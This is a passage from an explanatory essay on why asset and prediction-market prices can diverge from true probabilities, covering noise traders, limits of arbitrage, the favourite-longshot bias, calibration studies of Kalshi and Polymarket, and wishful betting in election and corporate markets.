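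where ρ\* is the average error, σ² is its variance and γ measures aversion to risk. The second term reflects today's mood and the third reflects lasting optimism. If the dividend is 5 cents and a fifth of investors overestimate next year's price by an average of 2 cents, lasting optimism adds 8 cents to the price. The effect is larger than the error because buyers expect next year's buyers to be optimistic too. The last term is the discount that investors demand because the mood might turn against them.

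Informed traders in the model know that the two assets pay the same, but they keep their bets small because they have to sell next year at a price that depends on the noise traders' mood. Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset, and may earn more than informed traders by bearing a risk that they created themselves. These results depend on informed traders having short horizons, since a trader who could hold both assets forever could ignore resale prices.

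Professional traders often have short horizons because they manage other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, illustrate the problem with two nearly identical contracts on German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay 5,000 marks immediately. The gap has doubled, so the trade looks twice as attractive, but clients who do not understand it see only a loss. They may reasonably conclude that the trader is incompetent and withdraw their money.

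In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a number *a* measures how strongly clients react to losses. If a fund invests all of its 100 million dollars in an underpriced asset that then falls 20%, it has 80 million left. Clients withdraw nothing if *a* is 1, but if *a* is 2 they withdraw 20 million, and the fund has to sell a quarter of its holdings when they are cheapest. Because managers know this could happen, they invest less in the asset to begin with.

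Informed traders may even buy an asset they consider overpriced. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier modelled traders who all know about a bubble but don't know when the others will sell. No trader can burst the bubble alone, and each can profit by staying invested and selling shortly before the crash.

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, tested whether hedge funds behaved this way, using the reported shareholdings of 53 fund managers from 1998 to 2000. At the market's peak in March 2000, the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales made up 31% of the funds' shareholdings, compared with 21% of the overall market. The reports omit short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares, and found that short positions had not cancelled the exposure. Griffin, Harris and colleagues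 (2011) likewise found that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers of technology shares before March 2000.

The funds seem to have timed their sales well, typically starting to sell a technology share before its price peaked. Their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other holdings showed no clear advantage. Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers knew about the bubble and chose to ride it. The evidence for skill is limited because it covers only twelve quarters. Managers who thought technology shares were fairly priced overall but were good at choosing among them could have had similar results.

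Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares, and clients withdrew about a quarter of one Tiger fund's assets in the last three months of 1999. Soros Fund Management, by contrast, raised technology shares from under 20% to about 60% of its holdings in a single quarter, and its main fund attracted new money. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that his fund would close.

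### Surveys and forecasts

These models show how mistaken beliefs could affect prices, but they don't show that investors hold such beliefs. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six surveys of investors' expectations in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014). The surveys largely agreed, although they covered groups as different as individual investors and corporate finance chiefs. Respondents expected higher returns after the market had gone up, and their expectations were highest when share prices were already high. Actual returns after periods of high expectations tended to be low. The evidence for this link with later returns is statistically weak because the data contain few separate booms, but the link between expectations and past returns is strong.

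Professional forecasters make similar mistakes about profits. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues sorted US shares by analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth. The 10% of shares with the highest forecasts returned about 3% over the following year, against about 15% for the 10% with the lowest. The favoured companies had grown fast before the forecasts, but afterwards they grew more slowly than analysts expected.

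Their explanation is that analysts overreact to real news. After a company grows quickly, analysts think of the next Google, because such companies are more common among fast growers than elsewhere. They forget that such companies are rare even among fast growers. The model expresses this as

$$\text{forecast}=E_t+\theta\,(E_t-E_{t-1}),$$

where *E* is the correct forecast, before and after the news, and θ measures overreaction. If good news should raise expected growth from 8% to 12%, an analyst with a θ of 1 forecasts 16%. The four economists estimate that θ is close to 1. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024), they extend the argument to the whole US market, where high forecasts of long-term growth have also preceded disappointing earnings and low returns. Analysts have commercial reasons to be optimistic, but a constant bias would not explain why their errors grow after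 good news.

### Stories that spread

Robert Shiller thinks economists should also study how beliefs spread from person to person. In *Narrative Economics* (2017), he used the mathematics of epidemics to describe popular stories, such as tales of ordinary people getting rich from a new invention. If *S* is the share of people who have not yet heard a story and *I* is the share who are repeating it, then

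$$\frac{dI}{dt}=cSI-rI,$$

where *c* is the rate at which the story spreads and *r* is the rate at which people lose interest. Suppose *c* is 0.4 a week and *r* is 0.2. The story gains ground until half the population has heard it and then fades, even if there is no news. If such stories move investors, a boom could start or end without any change in the technology's prospects.

The account is hard to test. Shiller traced stories by counting words in digitised newspapers and books, but journalists write more about an invention when its shares go up, so rising prices may be spreading the story. It is also easy to find a story that fits a boom after the fact. One fair test would be to choose the story in advance, estimate *c* and *r* from its early spread, and predict when it will peak. Another would be to compare people who receive the same news but hear different amounts of talk about it.

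Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons made such a comparison in 2011 using earnings announcements by large US companies, and found that investors in a city traded more if their local newspaper covered the announcement. Paul Tetlock found in 2007 that a pessimistic tone in a *Wall Street Journal* column preceded falls in share prices that soon reversed, as one would expect if the column conveyed mood rather than information. Both findings concern short-term effects, while Shiller's theory is about booms that last for years.

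### The discount-rate reply

Economists who defend market efficiency point out that share prices can swing widely without anyone making a mistake. If a share is expected to pay a dividend of 1 dollar next year, growing 5% annually forever, and investors require a 7% return, the share is worth 1/(0.07 − 0.05), or 50 dollars. If they come to require only 6%, it is worth 100 dollars, although expected dividends have not changed. Technology shares are especially sensitive to changes in the required return because most of the companies' expected profits are far in the future.

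When share prices are high relative to dividends, either dividends must grow quickly, later returns must be low, or prices must keep rising relative to dividends. John Cochrane's *Discount Rates* (2011) reports that in US data, low returns followed and dividend growth barely changed. Between 1947 and 2009, a market dividend yield one percentage point lower went with a return nearly four points lower over the next year. As with the long-run tests that Fama reviewed, the low returns could mean either that investors had been too optimistic or that they were willing to accept lower returns for holding shares.

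Surveys could help separate these explanations. If investors knowingly accept low returns in a boom, they should say in surveys that they expect low returns, but Greenwood and Shleifer found that they say they expect high ones. Treating the answers as risk-neutral forecasts, which put extra weight on outcomes in which money is scarce, does not resolve this conflict. Such forecasts of share returns should equal the safe interest rate, and Klaus Adam, Dmitry Matveev and Stefan Nagel showed in 2021 that survey answers do not fit this pattern. A better objection to the survey evidence is that the answers may matter little for prices. In 2021, Stefano Giglio and colleagues matched Vanguard clients' survey answers to their portfolios and found that optimists held only slightly more shares.

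Changing discount rates probably explain part of many booms, but they cannot explain why the stock market valued Palm at more than the company that owned 95% of it. The same discount rate should apply to Palm's shares whether investors hold them directly or through the parent company.

A market can be hard to beat even when its prices are wrong, as Thaler argued. Defenders of efficiency object that professionals rarely beat the market, and Michael Jensen found in 1968 that 115 US mutual funds had on average earned about 1% a year less than a simple portfolio with the same risk. But informed traders who face withdrawals and shorting costs may fail to beat the market even when they are right. Tiger, for example, closed after heavy losses, and by the end of 2000 the kind of technology shares it had avoided had lost more than half their gains from the previous two years.

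## When are prediction markets well calibrated?

Event contracts avoid most of the problems with reading probabilities from shares. They pay one dollar if the event happens, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate what success would be worth, and for most events the correction for risk is negligible. But traders disagree, and the price combines their opinions into a single number that depends on how much each trader bets.

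### What a price reveals about traders' beliefs

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed how little a price may reveal if traders are indifferent to risk. Suppose every trader has 100 dollars to bet. Those who put the chance above the price spend all of it on "Yes", and those who put it below spend all of it on "No". At a price of 30 cents, 100 dollars buys 333 Yes contracts or, at 70 cents each, 143 No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the market balances only when there are seven No buyers for every three Yes buyers. A price of 30 cents therefore means that 30% of traders think the chance is above 30%. In general, if a share *s* of traders buys Yes at a price π, then

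$$\frac{s}{\pi}=\frac{1-s}{1-\pi}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad s=\pi.$$

This leaves the average belief wide open. It is lowest if the Yes buyers put the chance barely above π and everyone else puts it at zero, which gives an average of π × π. It is highest if the Yes buyers are certain and everyone else is barely below π, which gives π + (1 − π)π. The average belief therefore satisfies

$$\pi^{2}<\text{average belief}<2\pi-\pi^{2}.$$

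At a price of 50 cents, traders' average belief could be anywhere between 25% and 75%. At 90 cents, the range narrows to between 81% and 99%. The result also holds when traders have unequal budgets, provided that richer traders are no more optimistic or pessimistic than poorer ones. It still holds if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards the price.

The price can also miss the average belief in less contrived cases. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the average is 10%, but the contract trades at 16.7 cents. A dollar buys six Yes contracts at that price but only 1.2 No contracts, so a few optimists can balance many pessimists. Indifference to risk removes one gap between price and probability but creates another here, because it makes traders bet everything on the slightest edge.

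Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more cautious traders. They assumed logarithmic utility, under which doubling one's money is worth the same to rich and poor. A trader with wealth *y* who puts the chance at *q* chooses the number of contracts *x* that maximises

$$q\log\big(y+x(1-\pi)\big)+(1-q)\log(y-x\pi),$$

and the best choice is

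$$x=y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

A negative *x* means a bet on No. With 100 dollars and a belief of 20%, a trader facing a price of 10 cents buys 111 contracts for about 11 dollars. Bets now grow in proportion to wealth and to the gap between belief and price. Adding up all traders and setting the total to zero gives

$$\pi=\frac{\sum_j y_j q_j}{\sum_j y_j},$$

which is the average belief, weighted by wealth. In the example with beliefs between 0% and 20%, the price is 10 cents if wealth is unrelated to belief. The weights may even help, since traders who have been right before will have more money.

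Logarithmic utility is a special case, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other levels of risk aversion. When beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within one percentage point of the average belief. The gap grew with wider disagreement and for prices near zero or one. Their argument is persuasive for an ordinary election contract, but weaker for a technology that some traders think is nearly impossible and others think is nearly certain, because the results may not hold when beliefs are split this way. Even when the price matches the average belief, only a record of outcomes can establish whether that belief is accurate.

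### Elections, markets and polls

The longest modern record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run for small stakes since 1988. *Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the market's prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. It used contracts that pay in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, so a price of 52 cents is a forecast of 52%. The market was closer than the poll to the final result 74% of the time. More than 100 days ahead, it significantly outperformed the polls in all five elections.

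Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien argued in 2008 that a poll should not be read as a forecast, because it records how people would vote today and large leads tend to shrink by election day. Once they discounted the leads accordingly, the polls predicted better than the Iowa market's prices. They also found that Iowa's winner-takes-all contracts implied more uncertainty than the polls warranted. However, Vaughan Williams and Reade (2015) corrected polls for bias before comparing methods across many US elections, and still found markets the most precise. Election betting also had a strong record before scientific polling existed, as Erikson and Wlezien (2012) acknowledge, so traders can do more than copy polls. But some of the markets' measured advantage over raw polls comes from interpreting polls correctly, which a statistician can do without a market.

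Before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket had Donald Trump ahead by 58 to 42, according to Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026), while most polling forecasters expected a very close race. Trump's victory is weak evidence for the market, since it favours a forecast of 58% over one of 50% by only 1.16 to one. Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* compares prediction markets with probabilities from S&P 500 options and argues that the markets were too confident in Trump. The election result cannot settle that question either, for the same reason.

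Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied over 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the election campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes their finding that 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These scores do not measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated exchange that priced every favourite at 67 cents would score only 67%, and an exchange can raise its score by listing easier questions. The study also found that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges. This is stronger evidence that some prices were wrong, because at most one of two different prices can be the right probability.

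### The favourite-longshot bias

Bets on long shots usually lose more per dollar than bets on favourites. Economists have documented this favourite-longshot bias at racetracks since the 1940s, and bets on Thaler's 100-to-1 horses are an extreme case. The bias may arise because bettors overestimate small chances or enjoy a gamble. Manski's model produces the same pattern without either, because disagreement among traders is enough to push the price of an unlikely event above their average belief.

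Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prediction markets were reasonably well calibrated shortly before contracts expired, but that for events further in the future, long shots were too expensive and favourites too cheap. Correcting the price of a distant event ties up a trader's money for longer, which may explain why these errors last.

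On Kalshi, the bias appears even in the last few days before a market closes. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts between 2021 and April 2025, all taken within ten days of closing. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers who paid more than 70 cents made a small profit after fees. The average contract lost about 20% before fees, even though one trader's loss before fees is another's gain. This is because the average gives a 5-cent contract the same weight as a 95-cent one, and cheap contracts lose a much larger share of their price.

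These losses exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants a forecast. The straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data implies that Yes contracts at 50 cents win about 50% of the time, those at 90 cents win 91%, and those at 5 cents win 3.4%. The errors are under two percentage points at every price, but for a rare event even a small error can be proportionally large. At 2 cents, the line implies a win rate of about 0.3%, so the price overstates the chance roughly sixfold. A straight line is a crude fit at the edge of the data, but the heavy losses on cheap contracts also suggest that their prices overstate the chance of winning.

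The bias may come partly from a preference for betting that something will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. Markets on whether a breakthrough will arrive by a certain date are often of this kind.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. The size and even the direction of the bias there depend on whether one averages over contracts or over questions. A question such as who will win an election can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate, so averaging over contracts gives it far more weight.

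| Method of averaging purchases below 10 cents | Return | Outcome frequency minus price |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| Every question counts equally | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

The first return is statistically compatible with zero, because a few large markets account for much of the money. In all three rows, the average gap between price and frequency is less than 0.25 percentage points, so the disagreement matters more to traders than to forecasters, although positive and negative errors can cancel in these averages. Longshot buyers lost money in politics and cryptocurrency by both of the study's main methods, but not in sports. In weather markets, they lost 25% by one method and gained 25% by the other. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that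 pooling can hide opposite errors in cheap and expensive contracts, and can mix early overpricing of long shots with late overconfidence in favourites.

### Subject, horizon and trade size

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how calibration varies across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each type of event and each length of time before the market closed, Le estimated a slope *b* that converts a price *p* into the frequency with which such contracts paid out. Leaving aside a general tilt towards Yes or No, the conversion is

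$$p^{*}=\frac{p^{b}}{p^{b}+(1-p)^{b}}.$$

Prices are calibrated if *b* is 1, too close to 50% if it is larger, and too extreme if it is smaller. The table applies Le's slopes for Kalshi to a contract priced at 70 cents.

| Subject | 3 to 6 hours before closing | 1 to 2 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 71% | 74% | 76% |
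| Finance | 71% | 67% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 67% | 69% |

Most prices are well calibrated within two days of the market closing but too close to 50% more than a month ahead. Prices in political markets are too close to 50% at almost every horizon, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. On Kalshi, the average gap between the price and how often the event happens is about 12 percentage points for politics, compared with roughly one or two for the other subjects.

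The 2024 presidential election alone could account for much of this pattern, because traders bought enormous numbers of Trump contracts at around 60 cents and all of them paid a dollar. But Le also found the squeeze in contracts on governors and the mayor of New York, and Erikson and Wlezien criticized Iowa's election prices on similar grounds. Bürgi and colleagues, however, found that errors were less closely tied to price in politics than in most other subjects. They counted every contract equally and looked only at the last ten days, whereas Le's 12-point figure gives heavily traded contracts more weight. The political squeeze is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is statistical noise.

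In Kalshi's political markets, prices were less well calibrated in larger trades, even though larger trades might be expected to carry better information. The slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so a 70-cent price corresponded to a probability of about 73% in the small trades and 81% in the large ones. The difference was not robust on Polymarket, and there was little sign of it in Kalshi's other subjects. Le suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions may be keeping political prices too close to 50 cents, but the data do not show who the traders were or why they traded.

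Sports prices are among the best calibrated, but they can be miscalibrated just before trading ends. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices matched outcomes almost exactly between half an hour and four hours before the end of trading, but not in the last ten minutes, when hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions overpay for insurance, but slow or uninformed late traders could produce the same pattern.

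Moshrefi also examined parlays, which pay only if several separate bets all win. If three unrelated bets each cost 50 cents, a parlay on all three should cost 12.5 cents. In 12,639 trades that combined different games, typical parlays of two to four bets cost what this calculation implies. Those with eight bets cost 7% too much, and those with eleven cost 31% too much, although few trades were that long. The single bets all came from the period when Kalshi's prices were accurate, so errors in the single prices cannot explain the excess. Parlays priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, but that figure comes from two weeks of games. A technology that needs several separate advances resembles a long parlay, and these results suggest that buyers may overpay for such combinations even when they price each part correctly.

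### Asking forecasters directly

If a price is roughly an average of beliefs, an alternative is to ask people for their beliefs and average the answers. In a 2017 study, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to either a market or a prediction poll, in which forecasters state probabilities and are scored for accuracy. Across 261 geopolitical questions, the market was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. It was less accurate than polls of forecasters working in teams when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result for miscalibration. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions. The traders competed for rankings rather than money, so the study may understate how accurate a commercial market can be.

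*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods using the same participants, who had to state a probability each time they placed a trade. After similar adjustments, the stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and combining the two was more accurate than using prices alone. The traders therefore had information that the prices did not fully reflect.

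The adjustments usually push an average away from 50%. If ten forecasters each hold a different piece of evidence, and each piece alone justifies a forecast of 70%, then all ten pieces together would justify a figure well above 70%, but the average is still 70%. A market price that only averages beliefs would be too close to 50% for the same reason, which might partly explain why political prices are squeezed that way.

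Whether a scientific finding will replicate is closer to the questions that matter for new technologies. In a 2015 study, Anna Dreber and colleagues gave researchers money to trade on whether published psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. If any price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market was right about 71% of 41 findings, compared with 58% for a survey of the same researchers beforehand. Traders were too optimistic overall, with an average price of 55 cents when only 39% of the findings replicated.

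Later projects reduced the market's lead over surveys. Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four of them in 2021, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences, and found that markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 71%. Researchers evidently know a good deal about which findings are fragile, and a survey can collect most of the knowledge that a market does. Replications also have features that few technology questions share: a written plan, a team that has already agreed to run the experiment, and an original paper that traders can read.

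### Conditions for informative prices

Prices have been most informative when the question has a clear answer that arrives soon, similar questions have come up many times before, some traders hold relevant information, traders on both sides can put up money, and trading is cheap. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

There is good evidence that prices become more reliable as closing approaches. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average error fell every day as closing neared, and both Page and Clemen's data and Le's show prices shifting from calibrated to overcautious at longer horizons. Moshrefi found an exception in the last ten minutes, but it is unimportant for forecasting a technology. Clear contract terms also matter because traders bet on how the exchange will settle a contract. In 2025, Polymarket users staked over 200 million dollars on whether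 President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit by the end of June. The price was partly a forecast of the ruling on what counted as a suit. He appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers that many news outlets called a suit, but the market settled as No.

Relevant information seems to matter more than the number of traders. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets that Google, Ford and a third company ran for employees to bet on matters such as sales and project deadlines. Although trading was thin and prizes were small, the markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower squared error than those of the companies' own experts. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, reports that the top 1% of profitable users on Polymarket take 76.5% of all profits. A few skilled traders correcting everyone else's mistakes could produce this pattern, but luck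 can also concentrate profits, and the paper finds only modest persistence in performance from month to month.

A prediction market needs some money on both sides, or nobody can correct a wrong price, but a market with a large volume is not necessarily more trustworthy than one with a moderate volume. Tetlock found in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008) that easier trading on Tradesports did not reduce pricing errors and sometimes increased them. Bürgi and colleagues found the largest bias in the fifth of Kalshi contracts with the least trading, but no steady improvement with more trading among the rest. PredictIt, which had the best score in Clinton and Huang's study, limited traders to 850 dollars per contract in 2024.

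Trading costs limit how precise a price can be. In May 2025, six days before the release of April's US inflation figures, a Kalshi contract on inflation above 0.3% cost 32 cents for Yes and 72 cents for No. A trader who put the chance anywhere between 28% and 32% could not expect to profit from either, even before fees. But trading costs do not explain most of the known errors. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots also lost money in markets without reported fees, and Le found that Kalshi's average fees were similar across subjects with very different calibration. In a sample of 1,019 Polymarket markets, *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) links wider gaps between buying and selling prices to more accurate forecasts, perhaps because specialists dominate small markets.

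Repetition lets traders learn from their mistakes. In the early 2000s, banks ran a market for bets on regular economic releases, such as monthly job figures, that was among the best calibrated on record. Refet Gürkaynak and Justin Wolfers called its forecasts "remarkably well calibrated" and "a modest improvement" on surveys, as quoted in *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets* (2026). In the company markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, errors generally shrank as traders gained experience and weaker traders left. However, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on long shots among Polymarket users at every level of experience.

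Repetition also lets outsiders correct biased prices. They can use Le's slopes to get a better estimate from a 70-cent political contract only because thousands of earlier contracts have settled. But most trading is on a narrow range of subjects. Sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), and over 80% of Polymarket's volume is in sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. A good overall record on either exchange is therefore weak evidence that its prices on other subjects are well calibrated.

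## Do traders' wishes move prediction-market prices?

Wanting an outcome can lead people to judge it more likely (wishful thinking) or to stake more on it even when they judge the odds accurately (wishful betting). Either could push a price above the true probability. These effects are hard to detect in share prices because nobody knows what each shareholder hopes for or what the share was really worth. In a prediction market, researchers can ask traders which outcome they prefer, watch how they bet, and wait for the result.

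### Party loyalty in election markets

Before the 1980 US presidential election, over 80% of Jimmy Carter's voters and over 80% of Ronald Reagan's voters expected their own candidate to win. People lose no money by answering a survey wrongly, so in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) studied people who had money at stake in university-run election markets.

The table shows what traders held at the close of a market on seats in the 1993 Canadian election. It leaves out complete sets of contracts, which are equivalent to cash.

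| Party | Share of all traders' holdings | Share of its own supporters' holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 50% | 63% |
| Reform | 17% | 36% |
| Progressive Conservative | 10% | 32% |
| New Democratic | 5% | 17% |

Party loyalty also affected how traders interpreted news. After the third debate of the 1988 US campaign, 78% of George Bush's supporters in the Iowa market thought Bush had won it, compared with 20% of Michael Dukakis's supporters. After all three debates, traders moved their money towards the candidate they thought had won.

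Yet the prices were accurate. On the eve of the four largest North American elections, they missed the final vote shares by an average of 1.75 percentage points. Forsythe and colleagues explain this accuracy with the marginal-trader hypothesis, under which a small group of less biased traders sets the price and everyone else accepts it. They counted a trader in the 1988 market as marginal if, on at least three days in the last three weeks, the trader had an offer close to the market price or had an offer accepted by another trader. Only 22 of the 192 traders qualified. They invested more than twice as much as the others, earned higher returns, and showed no statistically significant preference for their own candidate.

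The last finding is weaker than it sounds. Among the other traders, Dukakis's supporters bought about 2.9 more Dukakis shares a day than Bush's supporters did. Among the marginal traders the gap was 2.5, but the figures varied so much that this gap could be due to chance. The gap for Bush shares shrank from 2.7 among the other traders to 0.6 among the marginal ones. A study of the 1992 market by Kenneth Oliven and Thomas Rietz provides better support. They looked for clear mistakes, such as selling for 50 cents when another route would have brought 60. Traders who accepted other people's prices made such mistakes in 34% of their orders, compared with 6% for traders who set new prices.

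The marginal traders may also have had too little money to correct the price alone. If they invested, on average, twice as much as the other traders, they held about a fifth of the money. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, so if all the other traders overestimated one candidate by ten points, the price would still be eight points too high. The marginal-trader hypothesis therefore requires unbiased traders to bet far more aggressively than that model assumes.

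A simpler explanation is that opposing wishes cancelled out. Of the traders who gave an opinion on the first 1988 debate, 42 supported Bush and 42 supported Dukakis. If both sides are equally hopeful and equally rich, the average is right even if every trader is biased. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that there is no clear reason for the two sides to balance exactly. If 70% of the money were ten points too optimistic about one candidate and 30% were ten points too optimistic about the other, the price would be off by four points.

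### When everyone hopes for the same outcome

Traders' wishes cannot cancel out if all the traders share them. Forsythe and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with ten traders and two certificates, Blue and Green. Blue had a 30% chance of paying 1,000 units of play currency, and Green paid 1,000 if Blue did not. In some rounds, every trader would also receive a two-dollar prize if Blue paid. The prize gave them a reason to hope for Blue but did not change the odds. A cautious trader would buy Green as insurance against missing the prize. Instead, the average price of Blue rose from 438 to 485. The implied probability, measured as Blue's share of the two prices combined, rose less, from 34.0% to 35.7%, because traders overpaid for both certificates.

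Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, asked whether one trader's wishful bets can mislead the others. They had 32 students trade a series of assets in groups of four. Each asset was worth 50 dollars plus two random numbers, each between −25 and 25. Two traders in each group knew the first number and the other two knew the second, so each pair had to infer the missing number from how the others traded. Every trader also received a bonus that did not depend on trading. For half the assets, the bonus rose with the asset's value, and for the other half it rose as the value fell.

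Closing prices were $4.20 higher when traders hoped for a high value than when they hoped for a low one, and their post-trading estimates of the value were $3.63 higher. Traders in the same group also tended to make similar errors, as one would expect if the errors spread through trading. But two of the eight groups accounted for about 80% of the price difference, and in three groups prices were slightly lower when traders hoped for a high value.

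The second experiment was simpler and gave clearer results. Students bet on whether a card drawn from a deck would be red or black, and received a 50-cent bonus if a particular colour came up, regardless of how they had bet. The first group knew roughly how many red cards each deck held. They put 69% of their money on the colour they hoped for, but the probabilities they stated were accurate, so wishful thinking did not explain their bets. Three more groups then played with the same decks and bonuses, but knew only what the first group had done.

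| What the students saw | Money bet on the desired colour | Average overestimate of its chance |
|---|---|---|
| The approximate mix of cards | 69% | −0.7 points |
| The first group's stated probabilities | 56% | −0.5 points |
| The first group's bets and probabilities | 68% | 0.2 points |
| The first group's bets only | 84% | 5.5 points |

Students who saw only the bets took them as evidence about the cards. They failed to allow for the bettors' hopes, even though they had the same hopes. Anyone who infers a probability from a market price is in a similar position, because the price reflects only what traders bet, which may differ from what they believe.

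Seybert and Bloomfield expect wishful betting to matter more in financial markets than in election markets, since voters are usually split nearly evenly while almost everyone wants the economy to grow. The same would apply to a contract on a cure for a disease, which almost everyone wants. They add that having many traders in a market could weaken the effect, or could strengthen it because each trader has more to learn from the others.

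### Optimism inside companies

Employees usually want their employer's projects to succeed, so company prediction markets can help test whether shared wishes move prices. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied Google's markets between April 2005 and September 2007. Nearly 1,500 employees traded with an artificial currency that they could exchange for tickets in a prize draw. Contracts on outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by about ten percentage points on average. In markets with two outcomes, contracts on the good outcome traded at an average of 46 cents but paid an average of about 20 cents.

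The optimism was mostly about things employees controlled. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, extended the study to Ford and an anonymous basic-materials conglomerate. According to an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), Google's traders overpriced contracts on projects finishing on time by 24 points. They showed little optimism about demand for Google's products and were too pessimistic about outside news. The conglomerate's markets were almost all about external events, such as commodity prices, and had no general bias towards good news. Ford's sales forecasts had little bias either. But Ford employees also bet on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, and these contracts cost about 11 cents more than they paid out. Ford's traders could express optimism only by buying, so a general preference for buying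 might explain some of that gap.

Google's employees may have bet optimistically because they were hopeful or because they wanted to impress their managers, who could see the prices on the company's internal home page. There is some evidence for each explanation. Members of a project's team and their friends made a disproportionate share of the optimistic bets, and they had the most to gain from a high price. But new employees were also unusually optimistic. Cowgill and colleagues found that overpricing was about four points larger on the day after Google's shares had risen by an extra 2%, and that this effect soon disappeared. Traders trying to flatter managers would have no reason to bet more optimistically after the shares rose, so mood probably played a part. Traders also didn't always flatter managers. An executive joked about "the lack of brown-nosing at this company" after they correctly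 bet that Google would again fail to fill a senior post.

The optimism in Google's market faded, as errors in these company markets generally did. In the trend that Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted, the overpricing of good outcomes falls from about 21 points to zero. Experienced traders and those with good records bet against the optimists. The gap could also have narrowed because later projects went better, but the traders' behaviour suggests that they learned. Conditions were good for learning, because most questions were about familiar projects and all were settled within three months.

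Managers' wishes can also determine which markets exist. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project.

### Trading to move the price

Some traders might accept a loss to influence the public through a market's price. For example, a campaign could buy its own candidate's contracts to encourage donors. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that such traders can make prices more accurate because they lose money to better-informed traders.

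Their model builds on one by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a trader who knows an asset's value earns an average of

$$\text{profit}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u,$$

where σ<sub>v</sub> measures how uncertain everyone else is about the value and σ<sub>u</sub> measures how unpredictable the other trading is. Suppose σ<sub>v</sub> is 20 cents and σ<sub>u</sub> is 1,000 contracts. Knowing the value is then worth 100 dollars, and nobody will pay 200 dollars for research that would reveal it. If a manipulator's unpredictable trades raise σ<sub>u</sub> to 3,000, the knowledge is worth 300 dollars and the research pays for itself. The other traders also subtract whatever push they expect from the manipulator, so only surprises affect the price.

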